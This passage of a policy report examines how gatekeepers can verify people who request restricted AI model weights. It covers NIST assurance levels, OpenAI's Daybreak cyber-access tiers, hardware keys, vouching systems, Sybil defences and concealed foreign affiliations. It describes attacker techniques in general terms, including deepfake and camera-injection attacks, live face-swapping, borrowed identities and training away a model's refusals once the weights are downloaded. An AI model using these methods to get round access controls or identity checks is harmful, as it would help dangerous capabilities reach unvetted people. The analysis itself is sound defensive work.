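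NIST forbids companies from verifying people's identities by asking about details from their past, such as a previous address. Criminals can often buy or look up the answers.

The last step is manual review. NIST recommends that companies offer another route to people who can't pass the standard process. A "trusted referee" with extra training can handle cases such as a document in a former name, and an "applicant reference" can confirm the identity of someone they know. By contrast, when an applicant to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme fails a check, support staff cannot override the result or give details about it.

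NIST tells companies to prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records, because a fraudster could use each refusal to correct a set of stolen data. A gatekeeper can withhold that information and still have a person review the case. Gatekeepers of restricted weights should do this, because an honest researcher can fail the check over something like a blurred photograph.

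### NIST's assurance levels

The guidelines define three increasingly strict identity assurance levels (IALs) and a separate category for services that do no identity proofing.

| Level | What the service does | What it should limit |
|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | Does not have to connect the account to a real person | Nothing in particular |
| IAL1 | Checks the person's main details against reliable records and takes steps to connect them to the applicant | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of stolen personal data |
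| IAL2 | Collects more evidence and checks more rigorously that it belongs to the applicant, either remotely or in person | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception of staff |
| IAL3 | Has a trained agent deal directly with the applicant on site, and records a biometric such as a face or fingerprint | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

IAL1, the lowest level, required no proof of identity when ORCID claimed it in 2022. In July 2025, NIST (2025) moved services that don't verify identity into their own category, and IAL1 now requires identity checks. A vendor that advertises "IAL1" could mean either version, so the gatekeeper should ask which revision it follows.

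NIST also grades the evidence. "Fair" evidence can be a bank or mobile phone account, and doesn't have to include a photograph. "Strong" evidence must show a face or another biometric and come from an issuer under regular public oversight. "Superior" evidence must also contain digitally signed data, and its issuer must have enrolled the person in an attended session. According to NIST's slides on the revision, one superior document can now be enough for IAL2. This could help a gatekeeper with foreign applicants, because passport chips follow an international standard, so the gatekeeper would not have to learn what every country's identity card looks like.

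For a moderately dangerous model, IAL2 is a sensible minimum. It would stop most lone impostors, who would need a stolen document and a way to pass as its owner, and it would make each extra identity more expensive for an organised group. IAL3 is harder to arrange, because a gatekeeper with requesters in forty countries would have to send them to an agent or a supervised kiosk, or find local partners to meet them. IAL3 may be worth the trouble if only a few dozen people need a very dangerous model.

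No level of verification helps against an insider, who applies with their own passport and face. States pose a different problem because they can issue a genuine passport in an invented name, with a valid signature on the chip.

### Errors and generated images

NIST's identity assurance levels describe procedures, so two companies can both follow IAL2 and still make mistakes at different rates. The gatekeeper needs to know how often a company accepts impostors and how often it rejects genuine people. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial systems that check documents and faces, and a gatekeeper can ask a company whether it took part and how it performed. NIST also recommends periodic independent testing, including exercises in which testers play the attacker.

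An average error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 4,950 genuine researchers apply, including 1,000 whose documents or faces the software handles badly. If it wrongly rejects 10 per cent of that group and 2 per cent of the others, it will reject 179 people. That is 3.6 per cent of all applicants, which might look acceptable, but 100 of the 179 would come from the smaller group. These rates are invented, and a gatekeeper should ask for the real ones, broken down by country of document, skin tone, age and sex.

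If 50 impostors apply as well and the system accepts 5 per cent of them, two or three will get through. Even that figure depends on who the impostors are. A vendor usually tests its system against attacks it knows about, and a well-funded attacker may use a better one. The gatekeeper can use test results to compare vendors, but shouldn't read them as the chance that a system would stop a state-backed impostor.

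An attacker can now use an image generator to make a picture of a plausible identity document without a printer or photo-editing skills, and can animate a face to match it. The attacker can then show the forgery to the camera on a screen, though a good liveness test may detect this. Alternatively, the attacker can use an injection attack, in which software feeds a prepared video directly to the verification system as if it came from the camera.

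NIST added protections against deepfakes and injection attacks to the latest revision of its digital identity guidelines. A company can make injection harder by accepting only pictures taken through its own app, which can check whether the phone or its camera software has been tampered with. Reading a passport's chip protects better against fabricated documents because it doesn't rely on a picture of the passport. The company still needs a face check to confirm that the person holding the phone owns the passport, and that check remains open to attack.

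### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, is the largest recent use of identity checks to control access to AI capabilities. Approved people get models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. They use the models on OpenAI's servers or through a cloud provider and never receive the weights.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot in February. It explains that the same request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to attack it. OpenAI therefore wanted to know more about the person asking. Individuals could verify themselves with a photograph of a government document, which Persona processed, according to Willison (2026).

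In April OpenAI added more tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for using "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and for automating decisions over time, because the company did not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic took another approach with its Mythos Preview model, giving access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

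A company that admits only 40 organisations can get to know each one well, but it leaves out almost everyone else who could use the model for good. OpenAI's method reaches many more people and requires less judgement about each, but OpenAI also knows less about the people it admits. That is easier to accept when the company can watch what they do and close their accounts.

By August the programme had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for riskier work such as developing attacks to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The table combines those results with the programme's later rules.

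| Access | Who can apply | Main checks | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with access to the model | None for this programme | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; business verification for organisations | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Business verification, separate approval and enforced single sign-on | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

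The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so it understates how useful Blue is for everyday work such as analysing malware. Still, it shows that OpenAI releases little of the most dangerous assistance based on an individual's identity check. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have access as an exception.

Organisations go through a separate process. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the organisation's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. Red organisations must make their staff log in through a central company system. GPT-6 Cyber, a still more restricted model, needs another approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses that the organisation has registered.

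Someone who downloads weights gets more access than any of these tiers provides, because they can train away the model's refusals and use it unobserved. A gatekeeper that gave a dangerous model's weights to anyone who passed a document and face check would be granting more access than Red provides, on roughly the evidence OpenAI requires for Blue.

Even for Blue, OpenAI considers the intended use, the risk and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, in addition to the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. One user wrote in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that after completing Persona's check on a new account, they saw a message that their identity couldn't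 be verified or the account was ineligible. The message doesn't distinguish the two, so a genuine applicant can't tell what to correct. OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some individual users after finding a technical error in its verification.

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The programme can evidently handle many users, but the count doesn't show how many impostors it has stopped or admitted. OpenAI says on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work together with its other safeguards. Many of those safeguards depend on OpenAI hosting the model.

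### Hardware keys

An identity check confirms only who was at the keyboard on the day of the check. If someone later steals the password, the account still carries the verified name. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, links the passkey requirement to criminals' growing use of phishing and markets that resell accounts.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) said in May that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need stronger account security from 1 June. OpenAI later required a hardware key for all individual members from 1 September, then moved the deadline for existing members to 1 October.

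The key is a small physical device that stores a passkey, a secret that replaces the password. When the user logs in, the website sends the key a challenge, and the key signs it without revealing the secret. The signature works only for the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. OpenAI requires a certified key model whose passkey nobody can copy or back up to another device. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm it meets this requirement.

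An applicant must secure the account before the identity check begins, so a thief has less time to take over a verified account. A member who loses access because their security setup no longer qualifies must verify their identity again. Someone who loses every key can start recovery with a saved code, but must wait 48 hours before completing it.

A passkey ties an account to a device, and only indirectly to the verified person. It stops a remote thief from logging in with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a member from mailing the device to a buyer or logging in and letting someone else use the account.

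For restricted weights, a key is most useful between approval and download. If the gatekeeper approves a request on Monday and the researcher downloads the files on Friday, a thief who takes over the account in between could get the model. Requiring the key for the download prevents this. After that, the key protects only future downloads, because the researcher's copy sits on a university server whose passwords the gatekeeper doesn't control.

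### Real identities in the wrong hands

Document and face checks work best against people who invent an identity or steal one without its owner's help. They are much weaker when the owner cooperates. A real person can photograph their own passport, turn their head for the camera and pass every check, then hand the account to whoever paid them, so the person who receives the weights has not been verified.

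North Korean remote workers have shown that using another person's identity can work for a long time. US prosecutors have brought a series of cases over IT workers who got jobs at American companies under other people's names and sent earnings back to the regime. Some of the names were stolen, and others were lent or rented by their owners. Accomplices in the United States kept the companies' laptops at home and let the workers control them from abroad, so their connections appeared domestic. A gatekeeper that relied on network addresses to establish requesters' countries would not have detected this.

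These workers had a harder task than someone requesting weights, because they had to pass interviews, do a job and deal with colleagues for as long as they wanted to be paid. A hostile requester only needs the borrowed identity to last through one application and one download. The identity's owner might also be easier to persuade to lend it for an afternoon than for months.

A document check would probably have made it slower and more expensive for the Chinese laboratories to open the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported. The report doesn't show how many they could have opened if each account had required a different passport and a live scan of a different person's face. The same check would be a much smaller obstacle to somebody who needs only one account to obtain weights.

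A gatekeeper could make it harder to borrow someone's identity by combining the face check with the short technical interview suggested for people with published papers. If the two are separate, a paid stand-in can show their face while a hidden expert answers questions about the project by email. In a single video call, the same person has to match the passport and explain why the experiment needs the model's internals. The interviewer should ask questions that depend on earlier answers, since an accomplice could feed the stand-in a prepared script.

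An expert could still get past the call by using live face-swapping software to appear as the passport's owner, or a helper could whisper answers through an earpiece. The call also would not expose a competent researcher who has agreed to pass the weights to someone else, because that person would be answering truthfully about their own work. But far fewer people are both qualified and willing to do this than would rent out a passport.

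The gatekeeper should then send the download link only to the account that took part in the call, and ask for another face match if weeks have passed. If the requester has agreed to this use of their photograph, the gatekeeper can also send it to the supervisor or signing official at an independently obtained address and ask whether the person works there. If nobody at the university has ever seen the person, that is a strong warning sign. NIST warns that anyone who can intervene in a check might collude with an applicant, so verification companies must have controls against their own insiders. A gatekeeper's reviewers could also approve a friend more easily than an outsider could forge a passport, so the gatekeeper needs such controls too.

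### Keeping the documents

A collection of passport scans and face photos is valuable to criminals, and victims of a theft can replace their passports but not their faces. The stolen records would also show who works with dangerous models, which could help a state choose researchers to bribe or hack.

A verification company can keep the images and report to the gatekeeper only the person's name, the country and type of document, the date and the result. This reduces the number of copies but concentrates many clients' records in one company. NIST requires such companies to publish a policy for their clients on how they store and delete personal data, including what happens if they close or merge. A gatekeeper should read this policy before choosing a company and ask whether the company may use the images to train its software.

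If the gatekeeper deletes everything at once, it also loses the information it needs to recognise repeat applicants. OpenAI allows each individual to verify only one account or organisation. An earlier version of its rules let a document verify one organisation every 90 days, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported in 2025. A record of document numbers will catch someone who uses the same passport twice, but it will miss someone who later switches to a driving licence unless the company also compares names and birth dates. If someone has documents in two names, only stored facial data could connect the applications.

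How much identity data to keep should depend on the model. For most restricted weights, the gatekeeper could have the vendor delete the images after a few months, once the appeal period has ended, and keep the name, the result and a reference number for as long as the weights would be dangerous if misused. Those records are enough to identify the requester if a copy is traced back to them. For a very dangerous model, it may be reasonable to keep a mathematical template of each face for comparison, stored separately from the names. The gatekeeper should tell requesters this before they apply, because some honest researchers will prefer to do without the model.

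A document check collects far less information than a government background investigation, which asks about a person's history and contacts. This makes the intrusion on privacy easier to justify for a routine request, but the check also provides much less evidence about how the person will behave.

### Price per applicant

Verification companies' prices depend on volume and on which checks a customer selects, so the figures here are estimates. They are based on an assumed price of $2 for an automated check of a document and a face.

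If one applicant in ten needs a 15-minute manual review at $40 an hour, that adds an average of $1 per applicant, bringing the basic check to about $3 each, or $15,000 for 5,000 people. Requiring it only of applicants who have passed the cheaper email and affiliation checks would lower the total and spare the others from handing over a passport unnecessarily.

The $13 interview call costs much more than the software and brings the check to $16 per applicant. Interviewing 5,000 people would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time reviewer, who would have to understand the research. A gatekeeper would probably reserve interviews for its more dangerous models.

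Hardware keys are the most expensive item. Clauday, a news aggregator, reports in *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational* that the pair OpenAI offers with the manufacturer Yubico costs $68, half the retail price. OpenAI also accepts other compatible keys, and members need only one if they have a second login method of another kind. A researcher who already owns a suitable key would pay nothing. If the gatekeeper bought a pair for every researcher, it would spend more than twenty times as much on keys as on the basic identity check, so it should at least wait to buy them until it has approved the request.

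## Peer vouching and endorsement

A gatekeeper can rely on vouching, in which someone it already trusts states that a newcomer should be trusted too. This can show whether anyone in the field has worked with the requester, which an identity check can leave unknown even when it confirms their name.

Vouching is stronger evidence than an ordinary reference letter because the voucher (the person who vouches) already has standing with the gatekeeper and can lose it. The applicant chooses who writes a reference letter, and the writer may be as unknown to the gatekeeper as the applicant is and loses nothing if the praise is false. Vouching also differs from sponsorship by a university, because the voucher speaks from personal knowledge and commits nobody else.

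In many vouching systems, newcomers can eventually vouch for others. The system can then grow without much extra staff, but one bad admission can lead to many more.

### arXiv's endorsement system

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review, mainly in computing, physics and mathematics. Anyone submitting to a subject category for the first time needs an endorsement from an established author in that category. The newcomer starts a submission, receives a code from arXiv and passes it to a possible endorser, who enters it on a form and answers yes or no. One yes is enough. arXiv records a no as a negative vote and doesn't show the newcomer either answer.

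Endorsers should know the author or look at the paper. They only have to check that the paper suits the subject and that the author knows the basic facts of the field, not that the results are correct.

arXiv's software decides who may endorse. According to the help page *How do I become an endorser?*, an author typically needs two to five papers in the subject area that appeared on arXiv between three months and five years ago. Eminence and job titles don't count, and staff can't grant the status on request. The three-month minimum spares new authors from immediate requests and stops them from endorsing their friends the next day. But the paper requirement is a low bar for a determined fraudster, who could buy enough authorships for $2,000 to $5,000 at the $1,000 each assumed earlier, provided that arXiv accepted the papers.

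Until January 2026, many newcomers could skip this step because, as Jones (2026) reports, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable academic or research institution. arXiv's *latest news* page confirms that it changed its policy on institutional addresses on 21 January. An address can still help when combined with other evidence. In mathematics, for example, *Math Endorsement* says an author may be endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and claim a paper that a co-author has already submitted. The co-author's submission then partly serves as a vouch.

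Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, attributed its new rule to a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. The rule is "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people", he said in a summary carried by Library Learning Space (2026). Three months earlier, arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that his son had asked a language model how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the model produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content and advised registering at arXiv with an institutional email address. Singh called such addresses "leaky signals at best" and suggested discussing human endorsement for every first-time author.

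arXiv therefore stopped accepting an address alone as sufficient evidence for posting a paper, which is a much smaller privilege than downloading a dangerous model. It can also afford mistakes by endorsers, because its moderators may still reject the paper.

### When the endorser is a stranger too

A newcomer without a supervisor or colleague on arXiv has to find an endorser among strangers. arXiv suggests finding related papers and writing to their authors, though not to large numbers at once. Some newcomers post their endorsement codes on public forums and ask any eligible reader to enter them. One such post had a blank where the writer had meant to mention the endorser's own work.

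Martin Monperrus receives many requests for arXiv endorsement and says generative AI has increased them. In *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*, he asks for a LinkedIn profile with verified identity and a complete draft of the paper, which he skims and runs through an automated AI review. This is a sensible way to handle strangers, but it relies heavily on a commercial identity check and software, and a gatekeeper could use both without him.

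A gatekeeper should ask vouchers how they know the requester, for how long, and what they have worked on together. "We shared an office for two years" is much stronger evidence than "her proposal looked good". The gatekeeper can check the first answer by looking for joint papers or calling another colleague.

### Debian's signed keys

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, separates checking who someone is from deciding whether to trust them. Its developers use cryptographic keys to sign the software they upload. Each key has a secret half, which makes signatures, and a public half, which lets anybody check them. To link keys to people, two people traditionally meet, check each other's identity documents and confirm each key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it. They then sign each other's keys.

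These signatures form a "web of trust", in which a person can have some confidence in a stranger's key because people they trust have signed it. Someone applying to become a Debian developer normally needs signatures from two existing developers, but a signature alone doesn't mean that the signer would trust the applicant with anything. The applicant also needs an advocate who knows their work, and Debian then examines their skills and understanding of its rules.

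People can be careless even when checking identity. At a Debian conference in 2006, the developer Martin Krafft presented an identity card from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a country, and many people who checked it did not object. For restricted weights, it makes more sense to have identity documents verified by a company that checks them every day, and to ask the people vouching only what they know about the requester.

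Hackage, the archive for software written in the Haskell language, uses a simpler system. According to its *Endorse user* page, two endorsements give a user the right to upload packages, and nobody can undo an endorsement. The page also lists who vouched and when. A gatekeeper for weights should keep the same record, but probably in private, since a public list would show attackers whom to befriend.

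### Douceur's argument

Computer scientists have studied how well vouching can protect a system against Sybil attacks, in which one actor uses many false identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered a large network whose members know one another only through messages. He argued that without a central authority to certify identities, an attacker can always create false ones under realistic conditions.

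A member of such a network can test an identity directly or accept it on the word of others. A direct test is a task that one participant could not do twice at the same time, such as solving a hard computing puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as ten members. The network also has to test everyone at once, or the attacker can use the same computer to solve puzzles under one name after another, without limit.

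Vouching doesn't stop one attacker from gaining many identities. If the network accepts anyone with q vouches, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can gain extra identities if members test at different times. The attacker passes the test under one name with the first q members, under another name with the next q, and so on. With C honest members, the attacker can obtain C / q identities, rounded down. For example, if there are 1,000 honest members and two vouches are enough, one attacker can obtain 500 identities.

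Douceur says that to prevent this, all participants would need nearly equal resources, the whole network would have to test every identity at the same time, and the number of vouches required would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

A gatekeeper for restricted weights is a central authority, so it can demand a passport and a live face check from every requester and doesn't need vouches to show that two requesters are different people. But the argument about q vouches still applies to real people. If a newcomer needs two vouches, two corrupt members can admit any number of accomplices with genuine passports unless the gatekeeper limits how often each member may vouch.

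### How SybilGuard and SybilLimit work

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) describes a defence that works because an attacker can easily create many accounts but can't easily persuade many honest people to trust them. It models a community as a network that links members who know and trust each other. An "attack edge" is a link between an honest member and a dishonest one. However many false identities an attacker creates, those identities can connect to honest members only through attack edges.

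SybilGuard uses routes through this network:

1. Each member fixes a rule in advance that pairs every incoming link with one outgoing link, so routes that arrive by the same link always leave by the same link.
2. An honest member who wants to assess a newcomer follows a route of a set length from their own position. The newcomer's route starts from the newcomer's position.
3. If the two routes meet, the member can accept the newcomer. Long routes between honest members usually do meet.
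4. Routes from false identities must first cross an attack edge. After crossing the same one they all follow the same path, and differ only in how many steps they have left.
5. The system accepts only one identity for each possible number of remaining steps. An attack edge can therefore admit no more false identities than there are steps in the route.

In a simulated network of a million honest members, SybilGuard's routes had about 2,000 steps, so each attack edge could admit nearly 2,000 false identities. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) reduced this to about 10 by using many shorter routes. For n honest members, the theoretical limit on false identities per attack edge grows in proportion to √n × log n for SybilGuard but only log n for SybilLimit. In the simulated network, SybilLimit's guarantee also held up to about 100,000 attack edges, while SybilGuard's failed above about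 15,000.

These limits depend on Yu and colleagues' assumption that links represent strong relationships, such as those between coworkers or relatives, and not casual online contacts. If members accept a connection from anyone who asks, an attacker can create attack edges almost as easily as accounts.

The honest part of the network must also be "fast mixing", which means that someone following random links soon becomes about equally likely to cross any link, wherever they started. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from two social networking sites and from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough, even though the networks contained distinct communities.

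Even if every assumption holds, the result is less useful for model weights than for the systems Yu and colleagues had in mind. They wanted to stop false identities from outvoting honest members, and under SybilLimit an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outvote them in the million-member network. But a limit of ten false identities per deceived member still allows ten downloads of the weights, and one is enough for a leak.

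*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues) distinguishes defences that detect false identities from those that tolerate them but limit what they can gain. An API host could use the second kind by giving each group of connected users a shared allowance, but there is no equivalent for downloaded weights.

### Honest outsiders who look like fakes

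*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes, and found that all four in effect rank people by how well connected they are to a trusted member. The schemes favour that member's own community and do not reliably distinguish false identities from honest people in other communities.

To test this, Viswanath and colleagues created a network of 512 honest members and gradually rearranged its links until it consisted of two groups of 256 with only five links between them. At each stage they attached 256 false identities through 40 links and measured how often each scheme ranked a randomly chosen false identity below a randomly chosen honest member. As the two groups separated, every scheme's score fell close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

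They found the same pattern in eight real networks, where stronger community structure went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.81). Three of the four networks with the strongest communities consisted of physicists who had written papers together, and the network of relativity researchers had the strongest of all. The attacker in these tests placed links at random, and Viswanath and colleagues warn that a few carefully chosen links can be much more effective.

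Their result doesn't directly contradict the tests of SybilLimit, which used different networks. But it is a serious problem for a gatekeeper, since AI research also has specialised groups whose members mostly work with one another. A gatekeeper that started from a few well-known interpretability teams could mistake an honest group elsewhere for a cluster of fakes. It shouldn't reject anyone based on such a ranking. More modestly, it could use the same data to notice when a few vouchers account for many approvals and have a person look at those cases.

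### Ten corrupted members

Suppose a gatekeeper lets each trusted member vouch for three people, and ten members have taken bribes or lost control of their accounts to an attacker. Those ten can admit 30 accomplices. If newcomers may vouch immediately, the 30 can admit 90 more, who can admit another 270, for a total of 390 after three rounds.

The table shows how different rules change this result. It assumes that the corrupt members use all their vouches and help one another where they can.

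| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three vouches each, newcomers may vouch | 30 | 90 | 270 | 390 |
| Three vouches each, newcomers may never vouch | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Three vouches each, two needed per newcomer | 15 | 22 | 33 | 70 |
| One vouch each, one needed per newcomer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| One vouch each, two needed per newcomer | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

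A waiting period slows the attacker but doesn't change these totals. If newcomers must wait a year before vouching, the 390 admissions take at least two years instead of perhaps a few days. The gatekeeper can use that time to look for misconduct, but the first 30 still get in immediately.

Penalties can slow the growth further. Suppose the gatekeeper has a 10 per cent chance of exposing each bad newcomer during the waiting year. When it exposes one, it suspends the voucher and everyone else the voucher admitted. A group of three newcomers then has a 72.9 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of remaining able to vouch for others. On average the three rounds admit 30, 66 and 143 people, or 239 in total. If d is the chance of exposing each newcomer, the number admitted is multiplied by 3 × (1 − d)³ each round, so it shrinks only when d is above about 31 per cent.

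A gatekeeper would struggle to expose nearly a third of bad newcomers if it couldn't see what they did with the weights. arXiv can at least inspect the papers it receives, but enforcement may still be difficult. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of problems such as invented references, but research integrity experts doubt that it can police this at scale.

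For a dangerous model, the safest of these rules is to let newcomers download but never vouch, and to choose vouchers separately. The gatekeeper should also require two vouches from people who don't work together. Ten corrupt members with one vouch each could still admit up to five accomplices, so vouching can't be the only check.

### The patience behind the XZ Utils attack

Waiting periods depend on an attacker losing patience or making a mistake. The attack on XZ Utils, discovered in March 2024, shows why this is risky. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay.

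In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful improvements. The following spring, accounts under other names complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Those accounts had little other presence online, and many security researchers suspect they belonged to the same operation. By early 2023, Jia Tan could add changes directly and was soon publishing new versions.

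Two versions that Jia Tan published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands remotely on some Linux systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins on a test machine were about half a second slower than usual. Test versions of several Linux systems already included the code, but it had not reached most stable releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

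Jia Tan would probably have passed most of a vouching system's checks. The contributions were real and went back more than two years, so a one-year waiting period would have made no difference. An experienced maintainer who had worked with Jia Tan could honestly have vouched for this person. The complaints also show that an attacker can use false identities to make an honest person feel that refusing trust is unreasonable, even if those identities never vouch for anyone.

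Collin knew Jia Tan only online. A document check and a video call would have made the deception harder, though a state could still have supplied someone to pose as Jia Tan.

The attack took years because the attacker wanted control over software that millions of computers use. Someone who wanted only a single download would not have to keep up the pretence for as long as this attacker or the North Korean IT workers did.

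### Who can find a voucher

Vouching can help people whom institutional checks exclude. A programmer with no university post may have spent a year on a project with two respected researchers, who know more about her ability than a university's signing official knows about most of its staff. Vouching could also help a doctoral student with no publications.

A researcher who needs an endorsement has to know the right people. arXiv advises students to ask their thesis adviser or another professor in their department, which is easy at a university with several active arXiv authors. Since January 2026, an institutional email address alone no longer gives newcomers an automatic advantage, but those at such universities can still find an endorser in their department.

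An independent researcher complained about this to arXiv the same month and later published the exchange. The *Open Letter* (2026) alleges that the requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage, and proposes that arXiv accept papers provisionally and review them itself. The letter says arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions", even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. This is one side's account of one case, and it doesn't show how many capable people fail to find an endorser.

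Penalties for bad vouches could make the problem worse, because vouchers, like signing officials, would have a reason to turn strangers away. The gatekeeper could reduce this risk by punishing only vouchers who lied or were careless, and by letting any voucher withdraw without penalty before the download. It could also pay an independent expert to assess applicants who have no contacts, though the expert wouldn't know them personally.

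### The cost in vouchers' time

Published accounts of endorsement systems rarely measure how long a vouch takes, so the figures here are estimates. A voucher who has worked with the requester might need ten minutes to describe the relationship and confirm the project, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. A voucher who doesn't know the requester could need an hour to read the project plan and hold a call, which costs $60. The gatekeeper might spend another five minutes per vouch checking the voucher's standing and confirming that the statement is genuine, or about $3.30 at $40 an hour.

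Two vouches from colleagues would cost about $27 per requester, and two from strangers about $127. The gatekeeper pays less than $7 of either total unless it compensates the people who vouch. If it does, it should pay them the same whether they approve or refuse.

Finding enough people to vouch is hard. If 5,000 people apply and each needs two vouches, the gatekeeper needs 10,000 vouches. With a limit of three vouches per person a year, it would need at least 3,334 trusted people to admit everyone within a year. A gatekeeper that started with 200 could admit only 300 applicants in the first year. Raising the limit to 50 would cover all 5,000, but few researchers know 50 applicants well, and each corrupt voucher could do far more damage. The gatekeeper could instead require vouches only from applicants whose other evidence left doubts. If there were 500 of them, 334 vouchers would be enough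 with the limit still at three.

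## Undisclosed foreign affiliations and front institutions

Two colleagues can vouch honestly for a researcher without knowing that he also works for somebody else. A gatekeeper that cares about such ties has to look for them. It also has to decide which ones matter, because foreign posts, grants and co-authors are a normal part of research. Four situations are easy to confuse:

- A requester declares a post at a foreign university. The gatekeeper only has to decide whether it accepts that employer.
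- A requester names one employer and leaves out another.
- A requester works for a real military institution but gives it a civilian-sounding name.
- Somebody sets up a company or institute in order to apply.

The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber is the best-known example of a researcher who did not disclose a foreign employer. In December 2021 a US jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and of failing to report income from Wuhan University of Technology. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets. He would have passed any check of his Harvard post, publications or passport.

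There is no well-documented public case of a shell organisation applying for restricted model weights, but export officials deal with a related problem. According to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), officials refused 508 individual licences in 2025. In 437 of those cases, one reason was the risk that the goods would reach an undesirable user or be put to an undesirable use. The 437 refusals also cover genuine companies that might resell the goods, so the figure does not show how many applicants were shells.

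### Civilian names for military institutes

*Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske, 2018), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, is the most detailed public account of scientists using cover names. Joske estimated that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. Most appeared to be open about where they worked, but Joske identified two dozen new cases of scientists who had obscured it, at least 17 of whom went to Australia.

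Two dozen is about 1 per cent of 2,500, but this is not a reliable rate of concealment, because Joske relied heavily on published papers and about half of the scientists went abroad on short visits that left few traces online.

Some PLA scientists have claimed to work at institutes that do not seem to exist. Scientists from the PLA's Rocket Force Engineering University, which does research for China's missile programmes, said they came from the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". At least five of them went abroad as visiting scholars, including a major general who was one of the PLA's leading missile experts. Staff of the PLA Information Engineering University used the name "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute", which appears on more than 1,300 peer-reviewed publications. A gatekeeper that searched for either institute's papers would have found many and might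 have been reassured.

Other scientists used an outdated name. Nine of the 40 Chinese military scientists listed at a 2015 conference in Australia gave their employer as the Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping, which had become part of the Information Engineering University in 1999. Most of the others named their real institutions.

An applicant can also hide a military affiliation by naming a real civilian university instead. Yang Jian, who later became a member of New Zealand's parliament, had taught at a PLA language institute in Luoyang but named Luoyang University in his residency application. He told the media that "the system asked me to use the partner university". Confirming that the university existed would not have revealed this. The gatekeeper would have had to ask the university whether Yang had worked there, and a partner university might have said yes.

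A Norwegian case shows how differently people can interpret a foreign tie. In January 2015 Norway expelled Hu Xiaoxiang, a Chinese researcher at the University of Agder, and his supervisor because the authorities had concluded that Hu's work could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Hu's funding came from a Norwegian grant for offshore wind research. A court overturned both expulsions that September, and Hu's lawyer said there was no evidence that Hu had collaborated with China on weapons. The government later won an appeal in the supervisor's case.

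Joske then connected Hu to the Rocket Force university through its website, which listed his prize for a thesis on hypersonic aircraft and his Chinese government grant on the same subject. Neither the press coverage nor the ruling on the supervisor had mentioned that university. This is strong evidence of a hidden military affiliation, though it doesn't prove that Hu passed anything on.

### Where screeners look

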